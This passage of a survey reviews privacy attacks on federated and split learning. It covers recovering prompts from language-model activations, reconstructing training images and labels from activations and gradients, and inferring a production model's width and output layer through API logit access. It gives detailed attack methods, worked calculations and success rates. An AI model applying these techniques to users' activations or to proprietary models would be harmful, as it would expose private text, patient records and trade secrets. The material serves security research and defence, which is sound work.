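Their experimental results are compatible. The closed-form attack requires a fully connected first layer with ReLU units, and the modern classifiers have no such layer. ViT-B/16, for example, cuts each photograph into 196 patches and applies the same weights to all of them. The first layer's gradient is a sum over the patches, so the patches of a single image are mixed together like 196 examples in a batch, and the layer has no ReLU units to isolate one. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers to future work.

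The papers differ on what an honest server can do. Valadi and colleagues exclude closed-form attacks partly because these typically require the server to modify the model. The results with 128 images show that this isn't always necessary, so their conclusion doesn't show that networks starting with a fully connected ReLU layer are safe. They also exclude attacks that use a learned model of what the client's images look like, which they acknowledge can be considerably stronger.

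Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's abstract describes an "honestly trained network", but the passive tests of their closed-form result used random initial weights. The tests therefore represent the first round of training from scratch. Training changes which records activate each unit, and the paper doesn't measure whether this makes records easier or harder to isolate. It also leaves FedAvg to future work.

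In Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which patients with heart failure would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the national privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose patient data, and the project was not extended. The project used tabular patient data, so tests on large image classifiers are weak evidence about its risk. If its model was a small, fully connected network, the closed-form attack is more relevant. Hospitals that train on images can't simply rely on the negative results either, because medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolutions, similar to the settings where gradient matching worked.

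The amount of data behind each update may matter as much as the architecture. In the test of DAGER with 40 local steps, the client had only 16 short reviews. If a cancer centre trained on thousands of notes before sending an update, those notes would contain many times more tokens than any of these models has dimensions, and none of these experiments recovered text from an update that large. A centre that sends a gradient after every small batch gives the server a much better chance of recovering text.

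## Recovering a user's text from a language model's activations

The parties stop exchanging gradients once training ends, but activations still pass between them whenever someone uses a model that is split across machines. In split inference with a language model, the user's device runs the first few blocks (identically structured groups of layers) and a server runs the rest. The device stores only a small part of the model, and the text never leaves the device.

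Petals, a system for running large open models, pools graphics cards over the internet. Each participant hosts some consecutive layers and passes the resulting activations to the next, so strangers' computers receive activations computed from users' messages. Some safety auditors also receive activations, which they use to monitor a model. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, consider honest-but-curious auditors and inference servers that store the activations and try to recover the text later.

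A server or peer receives one vector for each token in the prompt. With Llama 3 8B, a 100-token prompt becomes 100 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

### Why activations identify the prompt

Some parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for example, gives almost the same result for a vector and for its double. It therefore seems possible that two prompts could end up with identical activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. Let r(s; θ) be the last layer's activation at the final token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. If s and s′ are different prompts, then with probability one

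r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The theorem covers decoder models such as GPT-2 and Llama. The starting weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must be real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness. This excludes ReLU units, which have a corner at zero, and weights rounded to a few bits.

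The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights copy the first differing token to the final position. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of landing in the set where the activations match. Training doesn't create matches either, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume. Someone could still make the activations match deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

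Computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for matches experimentally. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart after the last layer.

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits the activations, but it gives no way to find that prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of ten tokens, far too many to try. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between the activations of different prompts, so even a small error in the observed values could make a wrong prompt fit better than the right one.

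### Searching one token at a time

SipIt, the algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues derive from their theorem, recovers a prompt one token at a time instead of trying whole prompts. The attacker needs the model's weights up to the observed layer and the activations at every position. SipIt finds the first token that reproduces the first activation, then keeps that token fixed and searches for the second. As in DAGER's attack on decoders, this works because later tokens don't affect earlier activations.

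Suppose the attacker has recovered "chest" and the next observed activation is (1.0, 0.2). The attacker runs the model on "chest" followed by each possible next word. "Pain" gives (1.0, 0.2), "pains" gives (1.0, 0.3) and "scan" gives (0.4, 0.9), so the word is "pain". The two closest candidate activations are 0.1 apart, so an error of less than 0.05 in the observation couldn't change the answer. SipIt's guarantee for noisy activations likewise requires the error at each position to be less than half the distance between the two closest candidate activations.

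For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this search takes at most 1.28 million checks. SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with 65 minutes for trying tokens in random order. It also recovered every ten-token prompt from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. Each of these prompts took about nine minutes, and SipIt checked around 0.2% of the vocabulary.

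An attacker can also check whether a reconstruction is correct without seeing the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the last layer of GPT-2. For each position, they optimised an embedding to match the observed activation, tested the nearest real tokens and kept the first that fitted. They measured how far the chosen token's activation was from the observed one. For correctly recovered prompts, the running total of these errors stayed near 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token, the total jumped, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude higher. The check requires the exact weights and undisturbed activations. Attackers who extract training text from a model usually have no such check.

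With 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the attack recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates, a fifth of the vocabulary, and twice as many optimisation steps, it recovered 97.5%. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together, while content words were almost always recovered correctly. The method took 15 to 28 seconds per token in these tests. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered the text without error and took 0.65 seconds per token.

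### Optimising the whole prompt at once

ActInv, the attack that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, test on split inference, searches for all the tokens together. The server knows the weights of the whole model, including the client's blocks, and receives the activations h. It looks for a matrix of embeddings E, with one row per token, that minimises

distance(F(E), h)

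where F stands for the client's blocks. The search starts from the embeddings of random tokens and takes 2,000 gradient steps. The server then replaces each row with the nearest token in the vocabulary. This resembles the gradient-matching attack by Zhu and colleagues, with activations in place of gradients.

Fan and colleagues had the client run the first five blocks and tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. They used general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical questions averaging 112. Precision, the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct, was above 99.7% for every Qwen3 model on both datasets. For Falcon3 models, it ranged from 95.7% to 99.3%, rising with model size. These results suggest that if a hospital ran the first five blocks locally on patients' questions, the server could still read nearly all of the text.

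On Qwen3 8B, ActInv took 7.2 minutes per general question on one consumer graphics card. To compare it with SipIt, Fan and colleagues cut each question to a tenth of its length, which left fewer than four tokens on average. Both attacks scored above 99.6% on the average of precision and recall (the share of the original tokens recovered). SipIt took 4.9 minutes and ActInv took 0.8. This suggests that ActInv's joint search is faster, though such short fragments are a limited test.

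The paper also argues that the injectivity theorem guarantees exact recovery by ActInv. This doesn't follow, because the theorem covers only prompts made of real tokens, while ActInv searches over all possible embeddings. An embedding that belongs to no token could produce the same activations as the real prompt, and the nearest token might then be wrong.

Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* that false solutions of this kind are a serious problem in deep models. They studied a peer in a Petals-like system who knows the whole model's weights and receives activations after 60 of the 80 layers of Llama 65B. Optimising embeddings and taking the nearest tokens recovered only 38.5% of the tokens in airline reviews at the right positions.

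Two changes raised accuracy to 88.4%. First, a penalty kept each embedding close to some real token during the search. Second, the attacker then went through the prompt in order, and at each position tested ten nearby tokens and ten likely tokens predicted by a smaller language model, keeping the one that best matched the observed activation. The attack recovered without error 66% of names and other key terms, which often consist of several tokens.

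### What depth changes

Dong and colleagues use different attacks for shallow and deep layers. Their Embedding Recovery attack, which resembles ActInv, works near the input. In deeper layers, however, its gradients become enormous, around 10¹² at layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, and lead the search away from the correct answer.

Token Basis Selection (TBS), developed for deep layers, writes each unknown embedding as a weighted sum of fixed basis vectors and optimises the weights, using a function that keeps them from growing too large. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 basis vectors, so the attacker searches for 4,096 weights per token. In an older attack, the attacker had to find a weight for every token in the vocabulary, or 128,000 weights. Embedding Recovery also requires finding only 4,096 numbers per token, so the advantage of TBS over it comes from more stable gradients.

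Both attacks require the weights of every layer up to the observed one. The table shows their results for prompts of up to 63 tokens in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Layer | Attack | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| 8 | TBS | 82.6 | 48.2% |
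| 16 | TBS | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | TBS | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | TBS | 56.0 | 4.0% |

Recovery accuracy generally falls with depth, but F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. The optimisation stalled earlier at layer 16, and Dong and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the lower score. The score doesn't necessarily mean that layer 16 contains less information about the prompt than layer 24.

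Long prompts are also vulnerable. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, TBS reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 86.88, so roughly one token in eight was missing or wrong. With the best settings, the average F1 was above 96 on the longest prompts from two medical collections, although no prompt was recovered exactly. A typical error replaced "friend" with "boyfriend". Long texts can defeat an attack like DAGER because gradients mix all the tokens of a batch together, but an attacker who sees activations gets a separate vector for each token, so the available data grows with the length of the prompt.

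Recovery also depends on the model. On 50 long programming prompts, TBS recovered 64% of them exactly from the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with an F1 of 99.8. Dong and colleagues suggest that constant terms in Qwen's attention layers, which Llama 3 lacks, may make inversion easier, but they didn't test this directly.

Later layers in these models don't have to discard the text. Every block of Llama 3 8B outputs 4,096 numbers per token, whereas many image classifiers get narrower towards the output. Dong and colleagues think this constant width may be one reason their attacks work. Each block also adds its result to the vector it received, which makes it easier for information about the original token to survive. SipIt's running time rose only slightly between the first and last layers of GPT-2. Extra layers can make the search harder, but a better search method can make up for much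 of the added difficulty.

Fan and colleagues varied how many blocks of Qwen3 0.6B the client ran, and the attack's precision on medical questions fell from 99.9% with two blocks to 86.8% with seven. In this test, the client also set half of the numbers in the activations to zero, because the attack was otherwise too accurate to show a difference. The decline reflects the combined effect of depth and missing values.

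Fan and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly each layer resists inversion, the Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF). Suppose an attacker matches a layer's output with a small error δ, which leads to an error Δ in the input they recover. The layer resists inversion if Δ is much larger than δ. For small errors, δ ≈ ΔJ, where the Jacobian J contains the rates at which the outputs change with the inputs. PAF is supposed to measure the average amplification from δ to Δ over random errors. In Falcon3 1B, it ranged from 0.116 to 5.281. Activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside each block, had low PAFs in all four models tested. Fan and colleagues conclude that these functions are weak points, although many researchers had expected nonlinearity to protect the input.

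The formula in the paper doesn't support this conclusion. For a layer with one input and one output, it reduces to |J| / √(J² + 1). If the layer multiplies its input by 0.1, an output error of 0.01 corresponds to an input error of 0.1. The true amplification is therefore 10, but the formula gives about 0.1. If the layer multiplies by 10, the true amplification is 0.1 but the formula gives almost 1, so it ranks the two layers in the wrong order.

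The paper's own check points to the same problem. Fan and colleagues removed one layer at a time and repeated the attack, expecting it to improve most when they removed a layer with a high PAF. PAF would then correlate positively with the attack's success, but the reported correlations range from −0.59 to −0.81. Their ranking of layers is therefore unreliable, though ActInv's reconstruction results don't depend on it.

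### Attacking without the weights

A peer or auditor may not know the weights of the layers before its own, but this is a small obstacle when the unknown weights are adapters. In one test by Qu and colleagues on a fine-tuned version of Llama 65B, the attacker knew the public base model but not the adapters in the earlier layers. It alternated between estimating the adapters and reconstructing the prompt, and recovered 85.4% of its tokens.

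Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, consider a peer that knows none of the earlier layers' weights. The peer can still send its own prompts as an ordinary customer and record the activation vectors that reach its layers. It then trains a small classifier to recognise which token produced each vector.

This works because a token's activation depends mostly on the token itself, though also on the preceding text. When the researchers replaced "dog" with "cat" in "Look at the dog sitting on the floor", the activations after the first layer differed greatly at that word but only slightly at the words that followed. The classifier can therefore treat each vector separately, so prompt length doesn't matter and an error on one token doesn't affect the next.

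Luo and colleagues tested three attackers:

- One can send unlimited queries and has text similar to the victim's. About 200 examples of each token were enough to train the classifier, and its accuracy was above 90% at all the layers tested.
- Another also has unlimited queries, but its text comes from a different source. On GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of tokens from other Wikipedia text but only 61% from a set of questions, a quarter of whose tokens it had never seen. Adding artificial sequences that contained the missing tokens brought accuracy above 90% in most tests, at about 30 times the query cost.
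- The third has no text and may send only about as many tokens as the vocabulary contains. It labels the clearest vectors by comparing them with known examples, trains a classifier on these, and uses a language model to fill the gaps. It recovered more than half the tokens in early layers but did poorly in late ones.

The second attacker was less accurate on prompts containing personal details such as names and dates. The table shows its token accuracy after training on Wikipedia.

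| Model | After the first layer | About halfway | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 97.4% | 84.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 92.1% | 89.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2 | 92.6% | 91.4% | 83.9% |
| BERT | 98.3% | 95.8% | 86.0% |

These attacks depend heavily on their training data. When Fan and colleagues ran the first one on Qwen3 8B, it scored only 43%, perhaps because its training examples covered the vocabulary poorly.

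Dong and colleagues treat the problem as translation. The attacker runs its own texts through the target model, collects the activations, and trains a second language model to turn activations back into text. An auditor who is building a classifier may already have such pairs of texts and activations. For short instructions similar to the attacker's training texts, this attack on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 96.9 and recovered 61% of prompts exactly. It did better on these prompts than TBS had on Llama 2, without using any weights.

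The translation model was less accurate on unfamiliar material. After training on general instructions, the attack on Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 90.8 for long mental health prompts but only 60.4 for programming prompts. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than those of TBS, because it produces fluent text that may leave out whole sentences, while TBS tends to insert odd tokens, sometimes from other languages. But the translation model handles noise in the activations better, and such noise easily defeats TBS.

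An attacker may be able to tell from the activations whether the target derives from a public model. If it does, the attacker can instead train a copy and attack the copy with TBS. This worked much less well in tests by Dong and colleagues, with an F1 of at most 43.

An operator that gives an auditor the activations of every token should therefore protect them as carefully as the text. Sending only the final token's activation would block all the attacks described here, since each uses a vector for every position it recovers. That one vector still identifies the prompt, by the injectivity theorem, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't give an efficient way to recover the prompt from it and leave that to future work. Other researchers have reconstructed text from the single vectors that embedding models produce for whole passages, so an operator shouldn't assume that one vector is safe.

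## Recovering training examples and labels during split training

A party that hosts some of a model's layers can also attack during split training, when the activations come from training examples and the parties exchange gradients as well.

### One step of split training

Suppose a hospital has scans with diagnoses, and a company has the computers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The hospital runs a batch of scans x through its layers f and sends the company the activations h = f(x) and the diagnoses y.
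2. The company runs h through its own layers g and computes the loss ℓ(g(h), y).
3. The company updates its own weights and returns ∂ℓ/∂h, the rate at which the loss changes with each activation.
4. The hospital uses the chain rule to turn this into a gradient for its own weights θ_f, and updates them.

∂ℓ/∂θ_f = (∂f/∂θ_f)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂h

A hospital that wants to keep the diagnoses private can also hold the last layers. In this U-shaped version, the company runs only the middle layers, sends their output to the hospital and receives a gradient back at the second cut.

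In split training, each example has its own activations and returned gradient, so the attacker doesn't have to separate the records, as it would if a federated client had combined a whole batch into one gradient. The attack is harder than in split inference because the company may not know the weights of f and can't run its own images through it. These weights also change at every step, so the same scan produces different activations in each epoch. But the company receives activations from every scan many times, and it trains g together with f on the hospital's data, so g contains information about both f and the data.

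### Guessing the inputs and the layers together

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) assumes that the server knows only the architecture of the client's layers. The server starts with random weights for these layers and a guess at the image. It then alternates between adjusting the image with the weights fixed, until the guessed layers produce activations close to h, and adjusting the weights with the image fixed. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the image smooth. The attack needs no data resembling the client's.

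Many combinations of inputs and weights can produce the same activations, which weakens the attack. If the client's layer multiplies a number x by a weight w and the server sees 6, then x could be 3 and w 2, or the other way round. In small image classifiers, the mean squared error of the reconstructed digits rose from 0.048 when the client held one layer to 0.098 when it held six, though not steadily. For pictures of clothing, the error rose from 0.084 to 0.152.

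UnSplit did much worse on ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer classifier. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) gave the client 9 to 15 of the layers, and the attack produced only unrecognisable images. It also took more than an hour per batch.

### Training an imitation of the client's layers

A server with data similar to the client's can narrow down the possibilities. He, Zhang and Lee published such an attack on split inference in 2019, and Liu and Xiong (2024) describe and repeat it in *Ensembler*. The server places its own imitation of the client's layers in front of its real layers g and trains the imitation until the whole network does its task well. It then trains a decoder to turn the imitation's activations back into images, and applies it to the client's activations. In Liu and Xiong's tests, people could no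 longer recognise the reconstructed images once the client held more than six layers of the classifier VGG-16, or more than the first block of ResNet-18. Liu and Xiong warn that a stronger decoder might do better.

During training, this simple version can fail even with a good decoder. Zhu, Luo and colleagues found that the imitation learned to produce activations that g could classify but that differed from those of the client's layers. The decoder therefore reconstructed the server's own images well but the client's images badly.

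Their attack, SDAR, adds two *discriminators*, networks that learn to tell real data from fakes. The first compares the imitation's activations with the client's. Let f̃ be the imitation, (x′, y′) a public image with its label, and d(h) the discriminator's estimate of the probability that activations h came from the client. The server trains the imitation to minimise

ℓ(g(f̃(x′)), y′) − λ log d(f̃(x′))

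The first term rewards correct classification, the second rewards activations that are hard to distinguish from the client's, and λ sets the balance between them. The second discriminator trains the decoder to produce realistic images from the client's activations. The server keeps g fixed while it trains the imitation, so the joint training proceeds as agreed.

Zhu, Luo and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 equally between client and server. The table shows the mean squared error for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. PCAT is a similar attack without discriminators.

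| Layers held by the client, of 20 | PCAT | SDAR |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0237 | 0.0084 |
| 11 | 0.0337 | 0.0118 |
| 13 | 0.0382 | 0.0140 |
| 15 | 0.0568 | 0.0212 |

At the deepest split, SDAR's typical error is about 15% of the range from black to white. The recovered images are still clearly recognisable and only slightly worse than those obtained by a server that deliberately steers the client's layers. Removing the first discriminator raised the error to 0.0579, while removing the second raised it only to 0.0234. SDAR's error kept falling as training went on and the server saw more activations. Wider networks leaked more because they send more numbers per image.

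Half of the same dataset is close to ideal auxiliary data for an attacker, but SDAR also worked with less. When the server had only a twentieth as many images as the client, the error rose to 0.0297. On CIFAR-100, removing ten of the 100 classes from the server's images raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. But the server's images need labels, and they can't include classes that the client doesn't have. A company that helps to train a model on scans of a rare disease may have no suitable images.

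In the U-shaped version, the server also imitates the client's last layers, and it gives some public images random labels to keep this imitation from overfitting. SDAR inferred about 98% of the private labels on CIFAR-10 at every split tested. Some of that accuracy comes from ordinary classification, since anyone with thousands of labelled images can train a model to label similar ones. But PCAT used the same images and did no better than guessing at the deepest split.

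An attacker can also use imitation client layers for membership inference. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that attaches them to the server's frozen layers, which gives the attacker a complete model to query.

### Reading labels from the returned gradients

Sometimes one party has the records and the other has only the labels. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a media platform that knows what its users view and an advertiser that knows which of them bought its product. The platform runs the model's first layers, and the advertiser runs the rest and returns gradients. The platform is now the curious party, and it wants to learn which users bought the product.

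Let y be 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else. The advertiser's layers turn the activations h into a score s(h), which gives a predicted probability of buying p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the score is p − y, so the returned gradient is

∂ℓ/∂h = (p − y) ∇s(h)

Suppose the model gives two users the same probability, 0.1, and ∇s is (3, 4) for both. For the user who didn't buy, the gradient is 0.1 × (3, 4) = (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. For the buyer, it is −0.9 × (3, 4) = (−2.7, −3.6), with length 4.5. The buyer's gradient is nine times as long and points the opposite way.

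Real users have different values of ∇s, but Li and colleagues found that these vectors had similar lengths in both classes and always lay within 90 degrees of one another. The sign of p − y therefore still separates the classes. A platform that knows buyers are the minority can sort the gradients into two opposing groups and identify the smaller one as the buyers. Gradient length also helps identify buyers when they are rare and hard to predict, because the model is seldom confident about them and p − y is usually larger in magnitude.

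On Criteo, an advertising dataset, gradient length alone gave an AUC above 0.9 at each of the five points checked in the first 500 training steps. Gradient direction gave an AUC of 1, though this test gave the attacker the gradient of one known buyer. On a set of skin images, both attacks had an AUC close to 1 throughout training, so a party that held only the images could learn which patients had cancer.

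Li and colleagues left problems with more than two classes to future work. Erdoğan and colleagues handle them when the label owner holds only the output layer. The server tries every label on its own randomly initialised copy of that layer and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the real one. This method recovered every label in their tests. *Training on Fake Labels* (2024) also considers attacks on two-class and multi-class datasets.

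An attacker can learn about labels from activations alone, without gradients. *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a chain of parties that each train some of the layers. An honest-but-curious party can cluster the activations it receives to find examples of the same class. With medical records, for example, this would group patients by diagnosis without revealing what the diagnoses are.

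### Fine-tuning a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token, so its labels are the input text shifted by one position. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that leaking the labels therefore leaks the text. Even if the client keeps the first and last layers, a server with a copy of the last layers can apply them to its own output to get the predicted tokens. This attack recovers the private text only as accurately as the model predicts it.

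Knowing the client's first layers helps the server more. In the federated version that Jin and colleagues study, clients send their layers to the server for averaging after each round, so the server can use inversion attacks that need the weights. Even without these uploads, the server often knows the base model the client started from.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, show how far knowledge of the base model goes. Their attack, BiSR, combines activations with gradients:

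1. The server runs public text through the base model's first layers and trains a small decoder to turn the activations back into text. Applied to the client's activations, the decoder produces a draft.
2. The server knows which activations it sent to the client's last layers and which gradient came back. It adjusts the draft until the base model's last layers would return a similar gradient. This is gradient matching, but each position has its own gradient, so the word order is already known.
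3. It then refines the draft by matching activations, as ActInv does, with the base model's first layers standing in for the client's.

In the main tests on Llama 2 7B, the client held the first six blocks and the last five, and fine-tuned adapters. The public text was news articles with names, dates and similar details swapped for others. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Private fine-tuning data | Draft | With gradients | With activation matching | With both |
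|---|---|---|---|---|
| News with personal details | 95.7 | 96.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Encyclopedia text | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 85.4 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Practical everyday questions | 82.8 | 89.3 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| Programming tasks | 65.1 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 92.6 |

The news result overstates how well the attack works because the public articles came from the same collection as the private ones. The other rows are more convincing, and in them the later steps matter most when the public text is unlike the private text. Once the server has matched the activations, using gradients adds between 0.4 and 5.7 points, but at most 0.3 on GPT-2 Large.

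The quality of the draft depends heavily on the public text used to train the decoder. Chen, Qin and colleagues say it consistently scored above 50 across datasets, but a decoder trained on programming tasks scored only 39.1 on the news articles. One trained on articles with the personal details blanked out scored 74.2, compared with 95.6 when the details had been swapped for others. A server therefore needs text with plenty of names and dates, but they don't have to be the real ones.

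Training the client's layers further offered little protection. In one test, the client first trained its layers on programming tasks for up to 24,000 steps, which moved them further from the base model. BiSR's score on the everyday questions rose from 93.2 without this training to 95.1 after the longest run.

### Why a deeper split helps less than it seems

Chen, Qin and colleagues found that the decoder scored above 90 at shallow splits in the larger models and generally did worse at deeper ones. Politis and Pappas (2026) show experimentally in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* that gradients partly offset this decline. They split the 12-layer GPT-2 after its third or sixth layer and attacked 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens. The attacker had the public GPT-2 weights and 32 public passages, and used these to learn a linear map from activations to token embeddings.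 This map suggested candidates for each token, and the attacker kept those whose recomputed activations fit best.

A second attacker took half of its candidates from the gradients. At the top of a language model, the gradient at each position is

Σᵥ pᵥeᵥ − e_next

where eᵥ is the output embedding of token v, pᵥ is its predicted probability and e_next belongs to the true next token. This is the same p − y as in the advertising example, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The gradient therefore points away from the next token's embedding, although the layers between the top and the cut distort it.

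| Split after | Signals used | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | Activations | 97.4% | 43.1% |
| Layer 3 | Activations and gradients | 98.3% | 55.5% |
| Layer 6 | Activations | 94.2% | 13.7% |
| Layer 6 | Activations and gradients | 97.4% | 37.8% |

The share of passages recovered exactly is so sensitive to token accuracy because all 32 tokens must be right. If errors were independent, 94.2% accuracy per token would recover about 15% of passages exactly (0.942³²), and 97.4% would recover about 43%, close to the measured values. For medical records, token accuracy is usually the more informative measure, because a note with one wrong word still reveals the diagnosis. Using the client's fine-tuned weights instead of the public ones raised token recovery from layer 6 activations to only 94.8%.

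Moving the split from layer 3 to layer 6 reduces the attacker's token recovery by 3.2 percentage points without gradients, but by only 0.9 points with them. A deeper split puts more layers between the input and the activations, but fewer between the loss and the gradients. An attack using gradients alone recovered 24% of tokens at layer 3 and 50% at layer 6. Politis and Pappas attacked only the final model, using passages it hadn't trained on, so they didn't measure what a server could gain by combining its observations of the same text over many epochs.

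## Learning another party's model from partial access

Each party in a split model may also want to protect its own layers. A competitor with a copy of the weights avoids the cost of training, and even a model's width or which public model it came from can be a trade secret. An honest-but-curious partner can learn some of this information from the vectors it handles, and sometimes a paying customer can too.

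### Why outputs reveal a model's width

A language model ends with a linear layer. If the last hidden state h has d numbers and the vocabulary has l tokens, this layer multiplies h by an l × d matrix W:

z = Wh

The l numbers in z are the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The width d is usually much smaller than l. The first LLaMA models, for example, had widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

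Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of five and a width of two, and that the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4, −1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 7, 2) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 3, 3) |

An attacker who sees only the logits can work out that C's logits are B's minus A's. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of A's and B's, because its hidden state has only two numbers. In general, if the logit vectors are the columns of a matrix Q and the hidden states are the columns of H, then Q = WH. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, and a product can't have a higher rank than either factor. The rank of Q is therefore at most the width d, and it equals d if W has rank d and the prompts are varied enough. The attacker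 needs more than d prompts, since with only two they couldn't tell a width of two from a larger one.

Rounding errors make the columns look independent even when they aren't, so the attacker computes singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction. In the example they are 10.9, 3.9 and 0. In a real model the zeros become small positive numbers, so the attacker looks for the largest relative drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) and came within one dimension of the true width on five. On the smallest GPT-2 they found 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

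The same calculation recovers W itself, up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. This ambiguity is unavoidable because, for example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every hidden state would leave the logits unchanged.

Commercial services didn't return full logits, but in early 2024 OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual favourite, R. Turning logits into log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so differences survive:

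zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Here y stands for the reported log-probabilities. The researchers repeated this for the whole vocabulary to obtain every logit relative to R. They attacked five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
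| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same weakness at about the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

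OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about ten times as much if customers can't combine biases with log-probabilities. It still works with biases alone, because the attacker can search for the bias at which each token becomes the most likely output. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, since the layers before it are nonlinear. Later attacks have gone much further, but they start with access to the model's internals.

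### Solving for a hidden layer

Someone who sees both the inputs and the outputs of a linear layer can solve for its weights. Suppose one unit has weights a and b. If the input (1, 1) gives 5 and the input (1, −1) gives 1, then a + b = 5 and a − b = 1, so a is 3 and b is 2. Solving for a layer with d inputs requires d linearly independent examples, which ordinary use can supply. An activation function after the layer may offer little protection. ReLU, for instance, leaves positive results unchanged, so each one still provides a linear equation.

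Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *TEESlice* that if the hidden part has several layers with nonlinear steps between them, the attacker can train a substitute on the observed input-output pairs. The substitute imitates what the hidden layers do, though its weights may differ. In a chain of peers, the neighbours on either side of a participant could pool their records and copy its layers in this way. The attack in *UnSplit* was harder because the server saw the client's outputs but not the inputs.

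### Models split between protected and ordinary hardware

A company that installs its model on a customer's device must assume the customer can read its memory. The company can put the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip such as the enclaves in Citadel, but running a whole network there can be up to 50 times slower. Some recent server GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode, but in June 2024 the H100 cost more than 15 times as much as a high-end consumer card without one. Many designers therefore keep a small, sensitive part of the model in the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU.

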